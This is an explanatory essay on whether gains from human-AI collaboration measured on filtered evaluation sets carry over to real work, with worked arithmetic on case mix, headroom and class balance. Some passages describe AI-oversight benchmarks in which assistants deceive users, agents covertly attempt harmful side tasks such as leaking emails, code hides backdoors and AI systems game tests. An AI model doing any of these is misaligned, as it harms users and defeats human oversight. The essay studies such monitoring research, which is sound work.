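# Whether human-AI collaboration results from curated datasets carry over to real decisions

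## What human-AI collaboration experiments measure

Human-AI collaboration here means that a person and an AI system both contribute to a single answer. For example, a radiologist reads a scan with a program's assessment beside it, or a moderator decides whether a review is fake after seeing a classifier's prediction. Researchers have run hundreds of experiments to test whether people answer better with this help. Most of these experiments use an evaluation set, a fixed collection of cases with known answers, so that each decision can be scored. A hospital or a company, however, wants to know whether the same help would improve its own staff's decisions on the cases that actually come in.

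*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) describes a typical experiment. The researchers recruited 225 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and assigned each person to spot fake reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds. Everyone labelled 30 items. One group worked unaided. The researchers told a second group that an AI was 90% accurate, then showed them its label for each item. A third group also saw notes on the kinds of item the AI tends to get wrong, and the study was designed to test the effect of these notes. Scoring the AI's own labels on the same items makes it possible to compare people alone, people with the AI, and the AI alone.

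Twenty of the 30 items came from the full dataset, and the researchers took the other ten from two subgroups on which they knew the AI did much worse. This was reasonable, because an experiment on helping people catch an AI's mistakes has to include some mistakes. But it means the AI's score in the experiment applies to a set the researchers built, not to the full dataset.

### Augmentation and complementarity

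*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reports accuracy on two of these tasks. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone got 55% right, the AI alone got 73%, and people with the AI got 69%. In identifying birds, people alone got 81% right, the AI alone got 73%, and people with the AI got 90%.

H, AI and HAI stand for the performance of the human alone, the AI alone and the human with the AI. Augmentation means that the person does better with the AI than without it (HAI > H). Complementarity, which Vaccaro and her co-authors call "synergy", means that the pair does better than either does alone (HAI > max(H, AI)). The bird task shows both. The review task shows augmentation of 14 percentage points but no complementarity, since the pair finished 4 points below the AI. A researcher who measured only the people, with and without help, would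 report a success and miss that the AI did better alone.

The right comparison depends on the alternative. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that augmentation makes sense to measure where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, because the choice there is between a person with help and a person without it. Where the AI could do the job alone, an organisation that cares only about accuracy should use either the person or the AI, whichever is more accurate, unless the combination beats both.

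*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) formally defines complementarity by the errors that the human, the AI and the team make on a given dataset D, and traces the idea to work by Gagan Bansal and colleagues in 2021. Complementarity is a yes-or-no property, so a team that barely outperforms both the human and the AI alone has it just as much as a team that outperforms them easily. Because the definition is tied to D, the answer can differ for the same team on another dataset.

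Some experiments do find complementarity. In an experiment on deciding how much stock to order, *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) reports an average score of 0.534 for people working with a language model, against 0.484 for the better of the two working separately, a gain of about 10%. Even the "human-only" participants had a recommendation from a conventional operations-research algorithm. Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025), in *ChatBench*, had people answer questions from MMLU, a standard exam-style AI benchmark, first by themselves and then in conversation with a model. Riedl and Weidmann (2026) reanalysed those data in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*. People alone averaged 55.5%, OpenAI's GPT-4o alone averaged 71%, and people with GPT-4o scored higher than either alone. Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, scored only 39% alone but still raised people's accuracy by an estimated 16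 points.

That last result would have been hard to guess from the two solo scores. Chang and colleagues found that, in general, the AI's accuracy alone does not predict the accuracy of a person using it, so experiments have to measure the two together.

### Whether an effect is real, and whether it holds elsewhere

In *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, Campbell and Stanley (1963) distinguished internal from external validity. Internal validity concerns whether the treatment made a difference in a particular experiment. External validity concerns which other populations, settings, treatments and measurements the effect extends to. They added that the two often conflict, since a design feature that strengthens one may weaken the other. Giving everybody the same prepared cases with agreed answers makes it much easier to tell whether the AI's advice changed the scores,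 but it also makes the experiment somewhat less like anyone's actual job.

*Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference* (Shadish, Cook and Campbell, 2002) calls most experiments "highly localized" because they test one version of a treatment, usually in one setting, on a convenient group of people, with a few measures, at a particular date. External validity is the question of whether the causal relationship holds when the persons, settings, treatments and outcomes vary. The book's example is whether a preschool programme that improved the reading scores of poor African American children in Memphis in the 1980s would also improve the mathematics scores of poor Hispanic children in Dallas. The Dallas case is different from the Memphis one but no broader, and the same is true of most uses of an AI system compared with the experiment that supported adopting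 it.

For human-AI experiments it helps to list the cases separately from the people. Suppose a travel site read the fake-review experiment and wanted to give its moderators the same kind of help:

| Element | In the experiment | On the travel site (hypothetical) |
|---|---|---|
| People | US Mechanical Turk workers with high approval ratings | Moderators who do this every day |
| Cases | 30 items, ten of them from groups the AI handles badly | Every review that arrives |
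| AI system and interface | One model, with a stated accuracy of 90% | A model that engineers keep updating, inside other software |
| Setting | One short online session | A shift, with a queue and a manager |
| Outcome | Share of labels correct | Fraud removed, honest guests wrongly accused, time spent |

Any row of the table could change the result. Researchers give less attention to the cases than to the people, partly because they seldom treat the cases as a sample. Classical test theory assumes that test items are drawn at random from all the items that could have appeared, but Shadish and colleagues observe that few researchers draw them that way.

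The inventory experiment reports a p-value of 0.0001 for its complementarity effect, based on a test that resampled the participants but kept the three demand sequences they faced fixed. The p-value is therefore good evidence that similar people would show the effect on those three sequences, but it provides very little evidence about whether they would show it on a different one.

Riedl and Weidmann reanalysed 2021 data from Bansal and colleagues to account for uncertainty about cases, treating the items as a random sample from a larger pool. In the original study, 1,621 people gave 65,840 answers on two text-classification tasks and one set of logical-reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. The original analysis found that people with AI advice beat both people alone and the AI alone. In the reanalysis, that finding still generalised on the two classification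 tasks. On the LSAT task, people with AI advice did better on the questions in the study, but the data could not support the same claim about LSAT questions in general.

The reanalysis is also relevant to interface design. Bansal's participants saw a fixed recommendation with an explanation and could not reply to the AI. On every item that the AI got wrong, people who had its advice did worse than people who didn't. The chatbot users scored higher with the AI than on their own, even on questions that the AI could not solve by itself. Both arrangements count as "working with AI", but a result from one is weak evidence about the other.

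Egami and Hartman (2023), in *Elements of External Validity*, put the older scheme into modern notation. Let Y(1, c) be the outcome a person would have with the treatment in context c, and Y(0, c) the outcome without it. The experiment estimates the average of

Y(1, c) − Y(0, c)

over its own participants. The user of the result wants the same average for a target population, a target version of the treatment, a target outcome and a target context. No study is externally valid in general, on this view, only with respect to a target that somebody has specified. "Does it generalise?" has no answer until someone says to what.

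They also distinguish generalising the size of an effect from generalising its sign, which takes weaker assumptions. The sign matters more in practice. If the 14-point gain on fake reviews shrank to 5 points among professional moderators, the tool would still help them, but if it became a 5-point loss, the tool would make their performance worse. Shadish and colleagues make the same point about policy, noting that officials will often back a measure that helps some groups more than others but are less likely to back one that helps some and harms others.

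### The average result so far

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026) is the largest synthesis of these experiments. It covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers reporting peer-reviewed experiments with generative AI. AI agents found and screened the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers and a second AI system spot-checked the work. People with AI did better than people alone, by g = 0.53 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61), but worse than the better of the human or the AI alone, by g = −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18). In the same team's 2024 meta-analysis of 370 effect sizes, mostly from older kinds of AI, the corresponding figures were 0.64 and −0.23.

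Hedges' g puts different measures on one scale. It is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of scores among participants), with a small correction because small samples make the ratio too large. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. The gain in raw score that a given g represents depends on the standard deviation. If unaided people average 60%, a g of 0.53 means a rise to about 65% when the standard deviation is 10 points and to about 71% when it is 20.

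The two averages do not rest on equal evidence. Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes, about 9%, come with a score for the AI alone, so the complementarity findings come from just 54 experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that experimenters who measured the AI alone may have run different sorts of study from those who didn't. The negative result holds when outlying experiments are removed, though it shrinks to −0.20. For augmentation, smaller experiments tend to show larger gains, which can be a sign that small studies with disappointing results went unpublished. One standard correction found no missing studies to add, but the researchers do not consider that conclusive.

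Heterogeneity between experiments matters most for applying these results. The statistic I² is the share of the variation between results that chance in sampling participants cannot explain. In the 2026 analysis, it is 92.9% for augmentation and 93.8% for complementarity. Nearly all the variation therefore reflects real differences in people, tasks, systems and measures, and would remain if the same experiments were run with more participants.

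The 2024 analysis also reports the variance of the true effects, which, unlike I², shows how widely they differ in units of g. The variance is 0.40 for augmentation and 1.19 for complementarity. If the effects are roughly normally distributed, the range covering about 95% of comparable settings would be −0.6 to 1.9 for augmentation and −2.4 to 1.9 for complementarity. Although the average effect is positive for augmentation and negative for complementarity, people would do worse with the AI than without it in roughly one setting in six, and about four in ten settings would show complementarity. The complementarity estimate agrees quite well with the raw results for decision tasks scored by accuracy, where 140 of 315 comparisons favoured the pair over its better member.

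These ranges probably understate the uncertainty. The 2024 analysis weighted each result by the variation among participants but ignored variation among cases, even though some experiments used 500 distinct images and others as few as 15 items. The ranges also describe settings like those researchers chose to study, which Vaccaro and colleagues say may not resemble the ways people use AI outside the laboratory.

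Some of the spread tracks whether people or the AI did better alone. In the 2024 data, the combination beat both where people were better (g = 0.46) but fell short of the AI where the AI was better (g = −0.54). The bird and review tasks fit this pattern exactly, and the researchers guess that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. But who is better alone depends on the cases. The bird classifier's score of 73% on 30 items is 22 correct. If it reached its advertised 90% on the twenty ordinary items, it got 18 of those right and only 4 of the ten that the researchers added. On the ordinary items alone, it would have scored well above the participants' 81%, although they might have scored higher there too.

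## How evaluation cases are selected and filtered

A filter is any rule that keeps some cases and drops others before researchers run or analyse an experiment. A case usually passes through several filters between someone's work and an evaluation set. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, describe their filters in enough detail to trace a case through all of them. They studied how well people and an AI, separately and together, could check the facts in a chatbot's answers. Their cases came from real conversations with Google's Gemini, then called Bard, in late 2023 and early 2024.

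The researchers removed personal information, and a program split each answer to a user's question into sentences, because reliable verdicts are easier to get on a sentence than on a whole answer. For example, an answer about why some lakes are green might include the sentence "These elements act as fertilizers for algae", referring to phosphorus and nitrogen. Three raters trained in fact-checking marked each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, and the majority verdict became the reference answer. The researchers discarded any sentence that at least one rater thought needed no checking, which left 1,918 sentences.

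Few evaluation sets in this field start from material this close to real use, but the experiment still differs from the work of reviewing a chatbot's answers. A reviewer has to decide which sentences make factual claims, and the discard rule removed most of the sentences that would test this. Participants could still reply that a sentence needed no source, but the scoring treated that reply as "inaccurate".

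### Available data and reference answers

Most evaluation sets start further from practice, with data that somebody has already published. Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021) surveyed the field's experiments in *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* and found that researchers choose tasks based on which datasets are available. Many experiments ask people to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, largely because COMPAS, a well-known dataset of US defendants, is public. Hiring is studied much less, despite public concern about AI in recruitment, because suitable data are scarce. Another common task is to guess whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, a threshold that comes with an old dataset and that Lai and colleagues call outdated and somewhat arbitrary.

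Availability mainly determines which decisions get studied, but with language models it can also affect how good collaboration looks. A model may have seen a public test during training, in which case it will do better on that test than on new questions of the same kind, and its human partner will look less useful. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, acknowledge this risk for their own set of 1,886 items from nine existing sources. The items range from graduate-level science questions to transcripts in which an AI may be deceiving its user.

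Researchers also need to know the right answer to each case. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, built a set of 3,957 items from eight datasets on tasks that arise in overseeing AI. They required at least 90% of a dataset's labels to be correct and wanted the labels to come from experts or a curated answer key. Several candidate datasets failed these criteria because their labels came from an AI judge that nobody had checked against human judgments.

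Wrong labels distort results most when the AI is accurate. If 10% of the labels in a set of 1,000 yes-or-no cases are wrong, an AI that is actually right 95% of the time will be marked wrong on 140 cases, assuming the two kinds of error are unrelated. In 95 of those 140, the AI is right and the label is wrong. A study of whether people catch the AI's mistakes would then mostly penalise people for agreeing with correct answers. With an AI that is right only 65% of the time, the same labels produce 380 apparent errors, and only 65 of them are spurious.

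A strict label rule removes cases on which experts disagree or whose outcome nobody learned. A second opinion might help most on those cases, or it might not help at all because everyone is guessing, and results from the filtered set can't show which is true.

The rule that defines the right answer can also make a dataset harder or easier. Xu and colleagues showed participants 306 transcripts of AI assistants and asked whether the assistant's behaviour was suspicious. In one group of transcripts, Web of Lies, some assistants argued for false answers. A transcript counted as deceptive only if the user had abandoned a correct answer or lost a good deal of confidence in it. This rule excluded unsuccessful lies, which were presumably easier to spot, so the dataset is probably harder than the transcripts a monitor would read.

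In another group, SHADE-Arena, an agent does an ordinary job and may also carry out a harmful one. A transcript counted as honest if the agent finished the ordinary job but not the harmful one. A transcript could therefore count as honest even if the agent tried to leak someone's emails and failed, and a participant who noticed the attempt would be marked wrong.

### Input quality and answer format

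Researchers usually exclude poor images and complicated patients from medical experiments. *AI-Assisted vs Unassisted Identification of Prostate Cancer in Magnetic Resonance Images* (Twilt, Saha and colleagues, 2025) describes a reader study, an experiment in which clinicians interpret a prepared set of past examinations. Sixty-one readers from 17 countries looked for significant prostate cancer on MRI scans from 360 men, with and without AI. The researchers left out men who had already had significant prostate cancer or treatment for it, and scans with severe image distortions (artefacts) around the prostate. They confirmed the absence of cancer with at least three years of follow-up.

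The 360 scans came from a larger collection that mixed consecutive samples, meaning every case that arrived in a given period, with cases that researchers had selected. Twilt and colleagues list this mixture as their first limitation. About 34% of the men had significant cancer, and 84% of the scans came from one manufacturer's machines. The set excludes scans with artefacts, such as blurring, and men who had already had treatment. These exclusions could raise or lower the measured benefit, because an artefact makes a scan harder for both the reader and the AI. They also mean that a hospital can't use this set to learn what happens in such cases.

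*Evaluation of the Applicability of an Overseas-Trained Artificial Intelligence System* (2026) shows how much a small exclusion can matter. The study tested a mammography system on 676 breasts, 127 of them with cancer. Its AUC was 0.897, meaning that the AI gave a randomly chosen cancer a higher score than a randomly chosen cancer-free breast about 90% of the time. Without ten cancers that the study classed as "non-visible", the figure rose to 0.930. AUC is an average over the cancers, so the two numbers reveal how the AI did on the ten that dropped out:

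(127 × 0.897 − 117 × 0.930) / 10 ≈ 0.51

That is no better than chance. Excluding these cancers is fair when measuring how well the AI reads visible signs, but not when estimating how many cancers a clinic would miss. The study gives both figures.

Cases are also excluded because of their format. Xu and colleagues ran their experiment on a web platform, so they dropped questions with images, complicated tables or a lot of mathematical notation. They kept multiple-choice questions only if they had 2, 4, 5, 7, 10 or 11 options. The restriction on the number of options probably makes little difference, but excluding heavy notation may have removed some of the technical questions on which laypeople do worst, which would make human performance look slightly better than it is. In one set of science questions, the correct answer was always the first option. Real decisions offer no such cue, though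 Xu and colleagues doubt that it affected the results much.

Shi and colleagues included only items that a person and a model could both answer in the same form as the answer key. This excludes a lot of real work, such as writing a report on what an AI agent did or deciding which of its actions to investigate.

A format rule can also discard people's answers. One of Shi's datasets asked for four true-or-false judgements per question, and the program that read the replies accepted only one format. It discarded 25.8% of the ratings from people working alone, who typed their answers freely, but only 0.08% from people with one form of AI assistance, whose interface controlled the format. Each question's score came from a vote among the raters, and smaller panels vote less accurately. The discarded ratings explained most of the apparent advantage of assistance on that dataset.

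An earlier error had the opposite effect, making working alone look better than it was. On another dataset, leftover data gave the unassisted panel about seven answers per question, while the assisted panels had roughly three. Shi and colleagues found and fixed both errors, neither of which would have been visible in a table of final accuracies.

### Headroom

If an AI gets 98% of cases right, even a perfect partner can add only two percentage points, and few experiments are large enough to detect that. Researchers therefore look for headroom, meaning the AI or the human makes enough mistakes for an improvement to be measurable.

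Shi and colleagues reviewed more than 40 candidate datasets and tested a screening model on 100 to 200 random items from each promising one. They kept only datasets on which the model scored below 70%, and high scores were the most common single reason for rejection. The model scored 95.8% at detecting backdoors hidden in code, for example, and 96% on a dataset about AI systems that game their own tests. An overseer of AI would want both jobs done, so the final suite represents the part of oversight at which AI is still unreliable. The AI's reported accuracy of about 65% therefore partly reflects the cutoff. The screening was also a bit noisy, since a dataset on which the model's true accuracy is 73% has about a one in five chance of passing when 100 items are tested.

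Xu and colleagues instead wanted evidence that AI substantially outperforms laypeople on a large portion of the items, because they were interested in oversight of systems that are better than their overseers. For the deception transcripts only, they looked for tasks on which both people and AI would score below about 85%. The earlier meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that human-AI combinations tend to do worse than the AI alone when the AI is the stronger partner. Requiring a stronger AI therefore makes complementarity less likely, while capping the AI's accuracy makes it more likely. The AI outscored people by 19 points in Xu's set and by about 3 in Shi's. The models and participants also differed, but some of that contrast came from how the items were selected.

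Xu and colleagues also excluded one dataset after seeing the AI's score. SimpleQA Verified consists of short factual questions, and the AI, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, got 98.3% of them right. The researchers left it out of their tests of hybridisation, which means choosing case by case between a human answer and an AI answer. They added another fact-finding dataset that was harder for the AI. On the remaining 952 test items, the AI's accuracy was 68.9%. Putting back the 180 test items from SimpleQA gives

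(952 × 0.689 + 180 × 0.983) / 1,132 ≈ 0.736

or 73.6%. The AI's error rate falls from 31% to 26%, and the errors are all that a human partner could ever correct. Leaving the dataset out was reasonable, and the paper is open about it. The 73.6% isn't the "true" accuracy either, because no workplace receives questions in the proportions of these nine sources. But a single decision about what to include moved the AI's score by almost five points, which is larger than many of the effects that these experiments try to measure.

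Shi and colleagues removed two datasets that had passed their screening, one because it was unrealistic and slow to rate, and the other because it overlapped with a dataset they were keeping. They report the removals because, they argue, removing datasets after the fact makes results on complementarity impossible to reproduce.

Researchers can also leave room for improvement by removing information. Xu and colleagues deleted the AI assistants' written reasoning from the deception transcripts because it made the deception too easy for both people and AI to spot.

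An evaluation set can be even more heavily weighted toward cases that people got wrong. *Improved Cancer Detection Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019) used 90 mammograms on which a radiologist had originally missed a cancer, plus 32 normal ones. Seven radiologists judged each mammogram unaided and could then revise their judgment after seeing the AI's marks. The set gives the AI many chances to help, but it contains none of the cancers that radiologists had caught the first time, which a misleading AI could persuade a reader to dismiss. A gain on this set is evidence that the AI can point out cancers that people overlook, but it very likely overestimates the net effect in a clinic.

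### Class balance

Enrichment means deliberately raising the share of rare or difficult cases above their share in practice. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* (2026) took all 129 eligible malignant lesions from 2015 to 2020 and then drew 129 benign ones at random. If one case in a hundred were malignant, an unenriched set of the same size would contain two or three cancers, too few to measure how often readers find them. The researchers warn that enrichment limits their conclusions about measures that depend on how common cancer is, such as the share of positive calls that are correct. The researchers also told readers about the even split, to reduce the risk that readers would set their threshold for calling a lesion suspicious too high or too low.

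In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists read 758 mammograms, half of them with cancer, that other radiologists had already read in ordinary screening. Those earlier radiologists had correctly cleared 98% of the cancer-free examinations. In the study, radiologists cleared 67% of the same examinations without AI and 86% with it. AI therefore improved this figure by 19 points in the study, but could have improved it by only about two points in ordinary screening.

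The deception transcripts in Xu's set are similarly unbalanced, with about two-thirds of them deceptive. A rater who answered "suspicious" every time would score about 67%, which is higher than both the AI (58%) and the majority vote of the human raters (42%) scored on the SHADE-Arena transcripts. If one transcript in a hundred were deceptive, that rater would score 1%. Accuracy on such a set is hard to interpret without the class balance.

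### AI confidence

Unlike the other filters, a cut-off on the AI's confidence can also work in a real system, because the AI's confidence is available before anyone knows the right answer.

Jain and colleagues had their AI check each sentence 50 times and discarded the badly formatted attempts. They measured confidence as the share of the remaining attempts that agreed with the majority. Confidence was 0.62 or lower on 280 of the 1,918 sentences. The AI was right on 60.5% of these and 87.7% of the whole set, which implies about 92% on the other 1,638. People did better than the AI on the 280 low-confidence sentences but not on the full set.

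The 280 sentences are the right set for testing how to help people with the cases that an AI hands over to them, but an experiment on them alone would be badly misleading as a test of whether people or the AI are better at checking facts. The researchers picked the 0.62 cut-off because it was among those that gave the highest combined accuracy on these same sentences, so it would probably do slightly worse on new ones.

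Xu and colleagues selected the 10% of items in each dataset on which the AI was least confident, or 20% for one dataset, which gave 191 items. On the test portion, this filter lowered the AI's accuracy from 68.9% to 37.7%. Because the quota applied to each dataset separately, the AI's accuracy on the selected items varied widely between datasets. It was right on six of seven transcripts from one deception dataset and on none of 11 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic test. A system in use could reproduce this filter only if it could identify the type of task and rank its confidence within that type.

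### Simulated AI

In some experiments, researchers choose the AI's behaviour as well as the cases. In the study of reviews, satellite images and birds by Cabrera and colleagues, the researchers wrote the AI's answers themselves instead of using a working classifier, a method known as "Wizard of Oz". They made the AI correct on 19 of the 20 ordinary items, two of the five in one difficult group and one of the five in the other. This gave the AI an overall accuracy of 73%, although they had told participants it was 90%.

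Cabrera and colleagues told participants that the AI was 90% accurate, but to save time they used a set of items on which its accuracy was lower. To reach a real 90% with the same accuracy in each group of items, every participant would have needed to label 130 items instead of 30, which would take over an hour at the study's pace. Cabrera and colleagues argue that the mismatch should not affect their comparison between people who saw notes on the AI's weaknesses and people who saw only its answers, because both groups heard the same figure. That seems right, but the argument is weaker for the comparison with people who had no AI, since they heard no inflated figure.

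Researchers often simulate the AI. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people follow AI advice only when they should, and seven of them used a simulated AI. Lai and colleagues note that simulation lets researchers set the AI's accuracy, choose its types of error and try out explanations without building anything, but warn that it is difficult to invent realistic behaviour for a complex model.

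Which cases the errors fall on matters most for complementarity. Suppose a person and an AI are each right on 80% of cases. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong on only 4%, and someone who always chose the better answer would be right on 96%. If both tend to misjudge the same blurry photographs, so that both are wrong on 12%, that maximum drops to 88%. Shi and colleagues show that, in general, when the two accuracies are fixed, each additional percentage point of shared error reduces the possible gain by one point. Researchers who assign a simulated AI's errors at random make them unrelated to what people find difficult, which leaves more room for complementarity than a real model probably would. Cabrera and colleagues partly avoided this by placing most of the errors on cases that real models find difficult, such as two similar-looking species of wren.

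### The case for filtering

Researchers filter largely because an unfiltered set wastes most of the participants' time. Suppose the aim is to find out how often people get the answer right when the AI gets it wrong. This is a form of conditional accuracy, meaning accuracy computed separately on the cases the AI gets right and on those it gets wrong. The usual formula for the number of cases is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

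where p is the accuracy to be estimated, d is the margin of error, and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. With p at 0.5, the value that demands the most cases, and a margin of 7 percentage points, n is 196. All 196 have to be cases that the AI gets wrong. If the AI is wrong 30% of the time, a random sample needs about 650 cases to contain that many. If the AI is wrong 2% of the time, it needs 9,800.

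Xu's participants earned £15 an hour and took about three minutes per item. At that rate, with three people rating each item, testing a single version of the AI assistance would cost about £1,450 in wages for 650 cases and about £22,000 for 9,800. Radiologists would cost far more. Even a filtered set must be large to detect small gains. Xu and colleagues calculated that 250 items would be enough to show a difference between people and the AI, but that they would need 1,500 to detect a 1.6-point advantage, the size Jain and colleagues had found for hybridisation over the AI alone.

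A filter does much less harm if researchers record how strongly they applied it. For example, they could run the AI on 9,800 cases with known answers, show participants all 196 of its errors and 196 of its correct answers, and then weight the two groups back to 2% and 98% in the analysis. However, people who see the AI fail on half the cases may well trust it less than they would in practice, and weighting would not undo such changes in behaviour. Weighting also cannot restore kinds of cases that the filter removed entirely, such as the scans with severe artefacts or the datasets on which the AI scored 96%.

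The psychologist Douglas Mook made a more fundamental defence in *In Defense of External Invalidity* (1983). He argued that many experiments are meant to test a theory's prediction or to find out whether something can happen at all, not to resemble the world. His best-known example is Harry Harlow's work with infant monkeys, which clung to a cloth dummy rather than a wire one that gave milk. No wild monkey faces that choice, and Harlow's laboratory animals were not a fair sample of monkeys. The result still counted heavily against the theory that infants become attached to their mothers because their mothers feed them. In such cases the improved theory carries over to the world, and often it can be tested only in an artificial setting.

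Mook's argument applies well to much of the research on human-AI collaboration. Cabrera and colleagues found that people who saw only the AI's answers did worse on two similar species of woodpecker than people who had no AI. People who also saw a note about the AI's weakness on these birds did not do worse. This shows that AI advice can lead people into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided, and that a short warning can prevent this. Both conclusions hold even if the 30 items don't resemble the photographs birdwatchers take, though estimating how much the AI would help birdwatchers would require that resemblance.

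## How the mix of cases changes the result

Filtering a dataset changes its case mix, the proportions of easy, hard, rare and common cases. If the AI is wrong on a larger or smaller share of cases in the evaluation set than in ordinary work, the evaluation will give the wrong figure for the benefit of collaboration, even if people respond to each kind of case exactly as they would at work. This error can be large enough to reverse the result.

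### Team accuracy as a weighted average

Sort the cases by whether the AI's own answer is right. Let a be the AI's accuracy, so that the AI is right on a share a of the cases and wrong on the remaining 1 − a. Let t1 be the accuracy of people working with the AI (the "team") on the cases the AI gets right, and t0 their accuracy on the cases it gets wrong. The team's overall accuracy is then

T = a·t1 + (1 − a)·t0

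The first term is the share of cases on which the AI was right and the team was too. The second is the share on which the team corrected the AI. Since the AI alone scores a, the team beats it when

a·t1 + (1 − a)·t0 > a

Subtracting a·t1 from both sides gives (1 − a)·t0 > a·(1 − t1). In words, the team has to correct more wrong answers than it spoils right ones. Solving for a gives a ceiling on the AI's accuracy:

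a < t0 / (t0 + 1 − t1)

Suppose a team has t1 = 0.95 and t0 = 0.40, and its members would score 80% alone on the cases the AI gets right and 50% on those it gets wrong. The ceiling is then 0.40 / 0.45, or about 89%. The table compares two sets of cases, one below the ceiling and one above it.

| | AI right on 70% of cases | AI right on 95% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 71% | 78.5% |
| AI alone | 70% | 95% |
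| Team | 78.5% | 92.25% |

In 1,000 cases from the first set, the AI makes 300 errors. The team corrects 120 of them but changes 35 right answers to wrong ones, so it gets 85 more cases right than the AI alone. In 1,000 cases from the second set, the AI makes only 50 errors. The team corrects 20 of them but spoils about 48 right answers, so it gets about 28 fewer cases right than the AI alone. Both columns use the same t1 and t0, though in reality these would probably shift too once errors became rare.

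Augmentation, the team's lead over people alone, moves the other way, rising from 7.5 points on the first set to almost 14 on the second because the AI gives good advice more often. So a researcher who picks cases that the AI handles well will make the tool look better by this measure and worse by the other. The team shows complementarity only when the AI's accuracy is between 40% and 89%, and below 40% these people would do better without the AI.

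Within that window, the team's lead over whichever does better alone, people or the AI, peaks at an AI accuracy of about 71%, where the two are equally accurate. In general, as the AI's accuracy rises, the team's lead over the AI shrinks. Its lead over unaided people grows, provided that advice helps people when it is right and hurts them when it is wrong. The lead over the better of the two is the smaller of these leads, so it is largest where people and the AI tie.

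Spoiling fewer right answers can raise the ceiling more than catching more errors, because an accurate AI gives far more right answers than wrong ones. If the team in the example caught 80% of the AI's errors instead of 40%, the ceiling would rise from 89% to 94%. If it still caught 40% but spoiled 1% of the AI's right answers instead of 5%, the ceiling would rise to almost 98%.

This may be why a team can outperform an AI that is clearly better than its human members. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested people who review whether a case meets the requirements for a default judgment, a ruling against a defendant who never responded to a lawsuit. Unassisted reviewers were less accurate than the AI on every requirement, but assisted reviewers generally did better than both. They caught most of the AI's wrong recommendations and accepted most of the correct ones.

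### Matching the AI to the people

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) lists eight earlier results on whether explaining an AI's answers helps people decide. The explanations raised people's accuracy, but people with the AI did not beat the AI alone in any of the eight. In one, on nutrition, people scored 46% alone and 74% with help, and the AI scored 75%. Bansal and colleagues suspected that the AI's large advantage left little room for people and the AI together to do better than the AI alone, so they chose cases that would test people with an AI of about their own level.

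The researchers used three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, and answering LSAT questions. Pilot participants working alone got 87% of the beer reviews and 85% of the book reviews right. For each review task, the researchers then picked 50 unambiguous reviews on which their classifier scored 84%, with equal numbers of false positives and false negatives. The 20 LSAT questions came from a preparation book, and the AI got 13 of them right (65%), close to the 67% that people scored in the pilot. In every condition where people had the AI's help, they did better than either people or the AI alone. On the beer reviews, for example, people who saw the AI's answer and its confidence scored 89%, against 82% for people alone and 84% for the AI.

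This was a sensible design for studying how people and an AI can correct each other. But the sample was chosen to produce the 84%, and going by the arithmetic, the result would not hold with a much more accurate AI. Riedl and Weidmann's reanalysis of these data includes enough figures to calculate t1 and t0 for each task, along with the accuracy of unaided people on the same two groups of cases.

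| Task | AI accuracy | People alone, AI right / wrong | Team, AI right / wrong | Ceiling for beating the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book reviews | 84% | 89% / 81% | 95% / 70% | about 94% |
| Beer reviews | 84% | 81% / 86% | 92% / 73% | about 90% |
| LSAT questions | 65% | 58% / 59% | 83% / 44% | about 72% |

If the AI had answered 15 of the 20 LSAT questions correctly instead of 13, and people had followed it at the same rates, the team would have scored 73% against the AI's 75%, reversing the published finding. Reversing the review results would take a larger change, but a classifier that was right on 95% of the reviews would have beaten the team on both review tasks.

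The table also supports an explanation Bansal and colleagues gave for the small gain on book reviews, which is that the AI's errors overlapped with people's own. Unaided people did worse on the book reviews the AI got wrong than on those it got right, whereas on beer reviews they did slightly better on the ones the AI got wrong.

### Explanations and deference

The case mix also affects comparisons between interfaces. If a new feature raises t1 by x points and lowers t0 by y points, it raises the team's accuracy only when

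a·x > (1 − a)·y

When the AI is right on 84% of cases, a one-point gain in accuracy on those cases offsets a loss of more than five points on the others. Bansal and colleagues found roughly this kind of trade. When the AI explained its answer, people tended to do better if the answer was right and, on the beer reviews and LSAT questions, worse if it was wrong. The net change was close to zero, and they concluded that explanations did not improve on showing the AI's confidence alone. That conclusion is correct for their mix of cases, but the same explanations might have looked helpful with fewer AI errors in the set, or harmful with more.

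A feature can even raise accuracy without improving anyone's judgment. A person who faces two options and follows the AI on a fixed share r of cases, whether or not it is right, has t1 = r and t0 = 1 − r. The ceiling is then 50% for any r below 1, so this person can only improve on an AI that is right less than half the time. But if the AI is right on 70% of cases, a feature that persuades them to follow it 80% of the time instead of 60% raises their accuracy from 54% to 62%. The same change lowers their accuracy from 46% to 38% on a set where the AI is right on 30% of cases. Schoeffer, in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy*, makes the general point that "blindly" following the AI more often can increase accuracy even if people get no better at telling good advice from bad.

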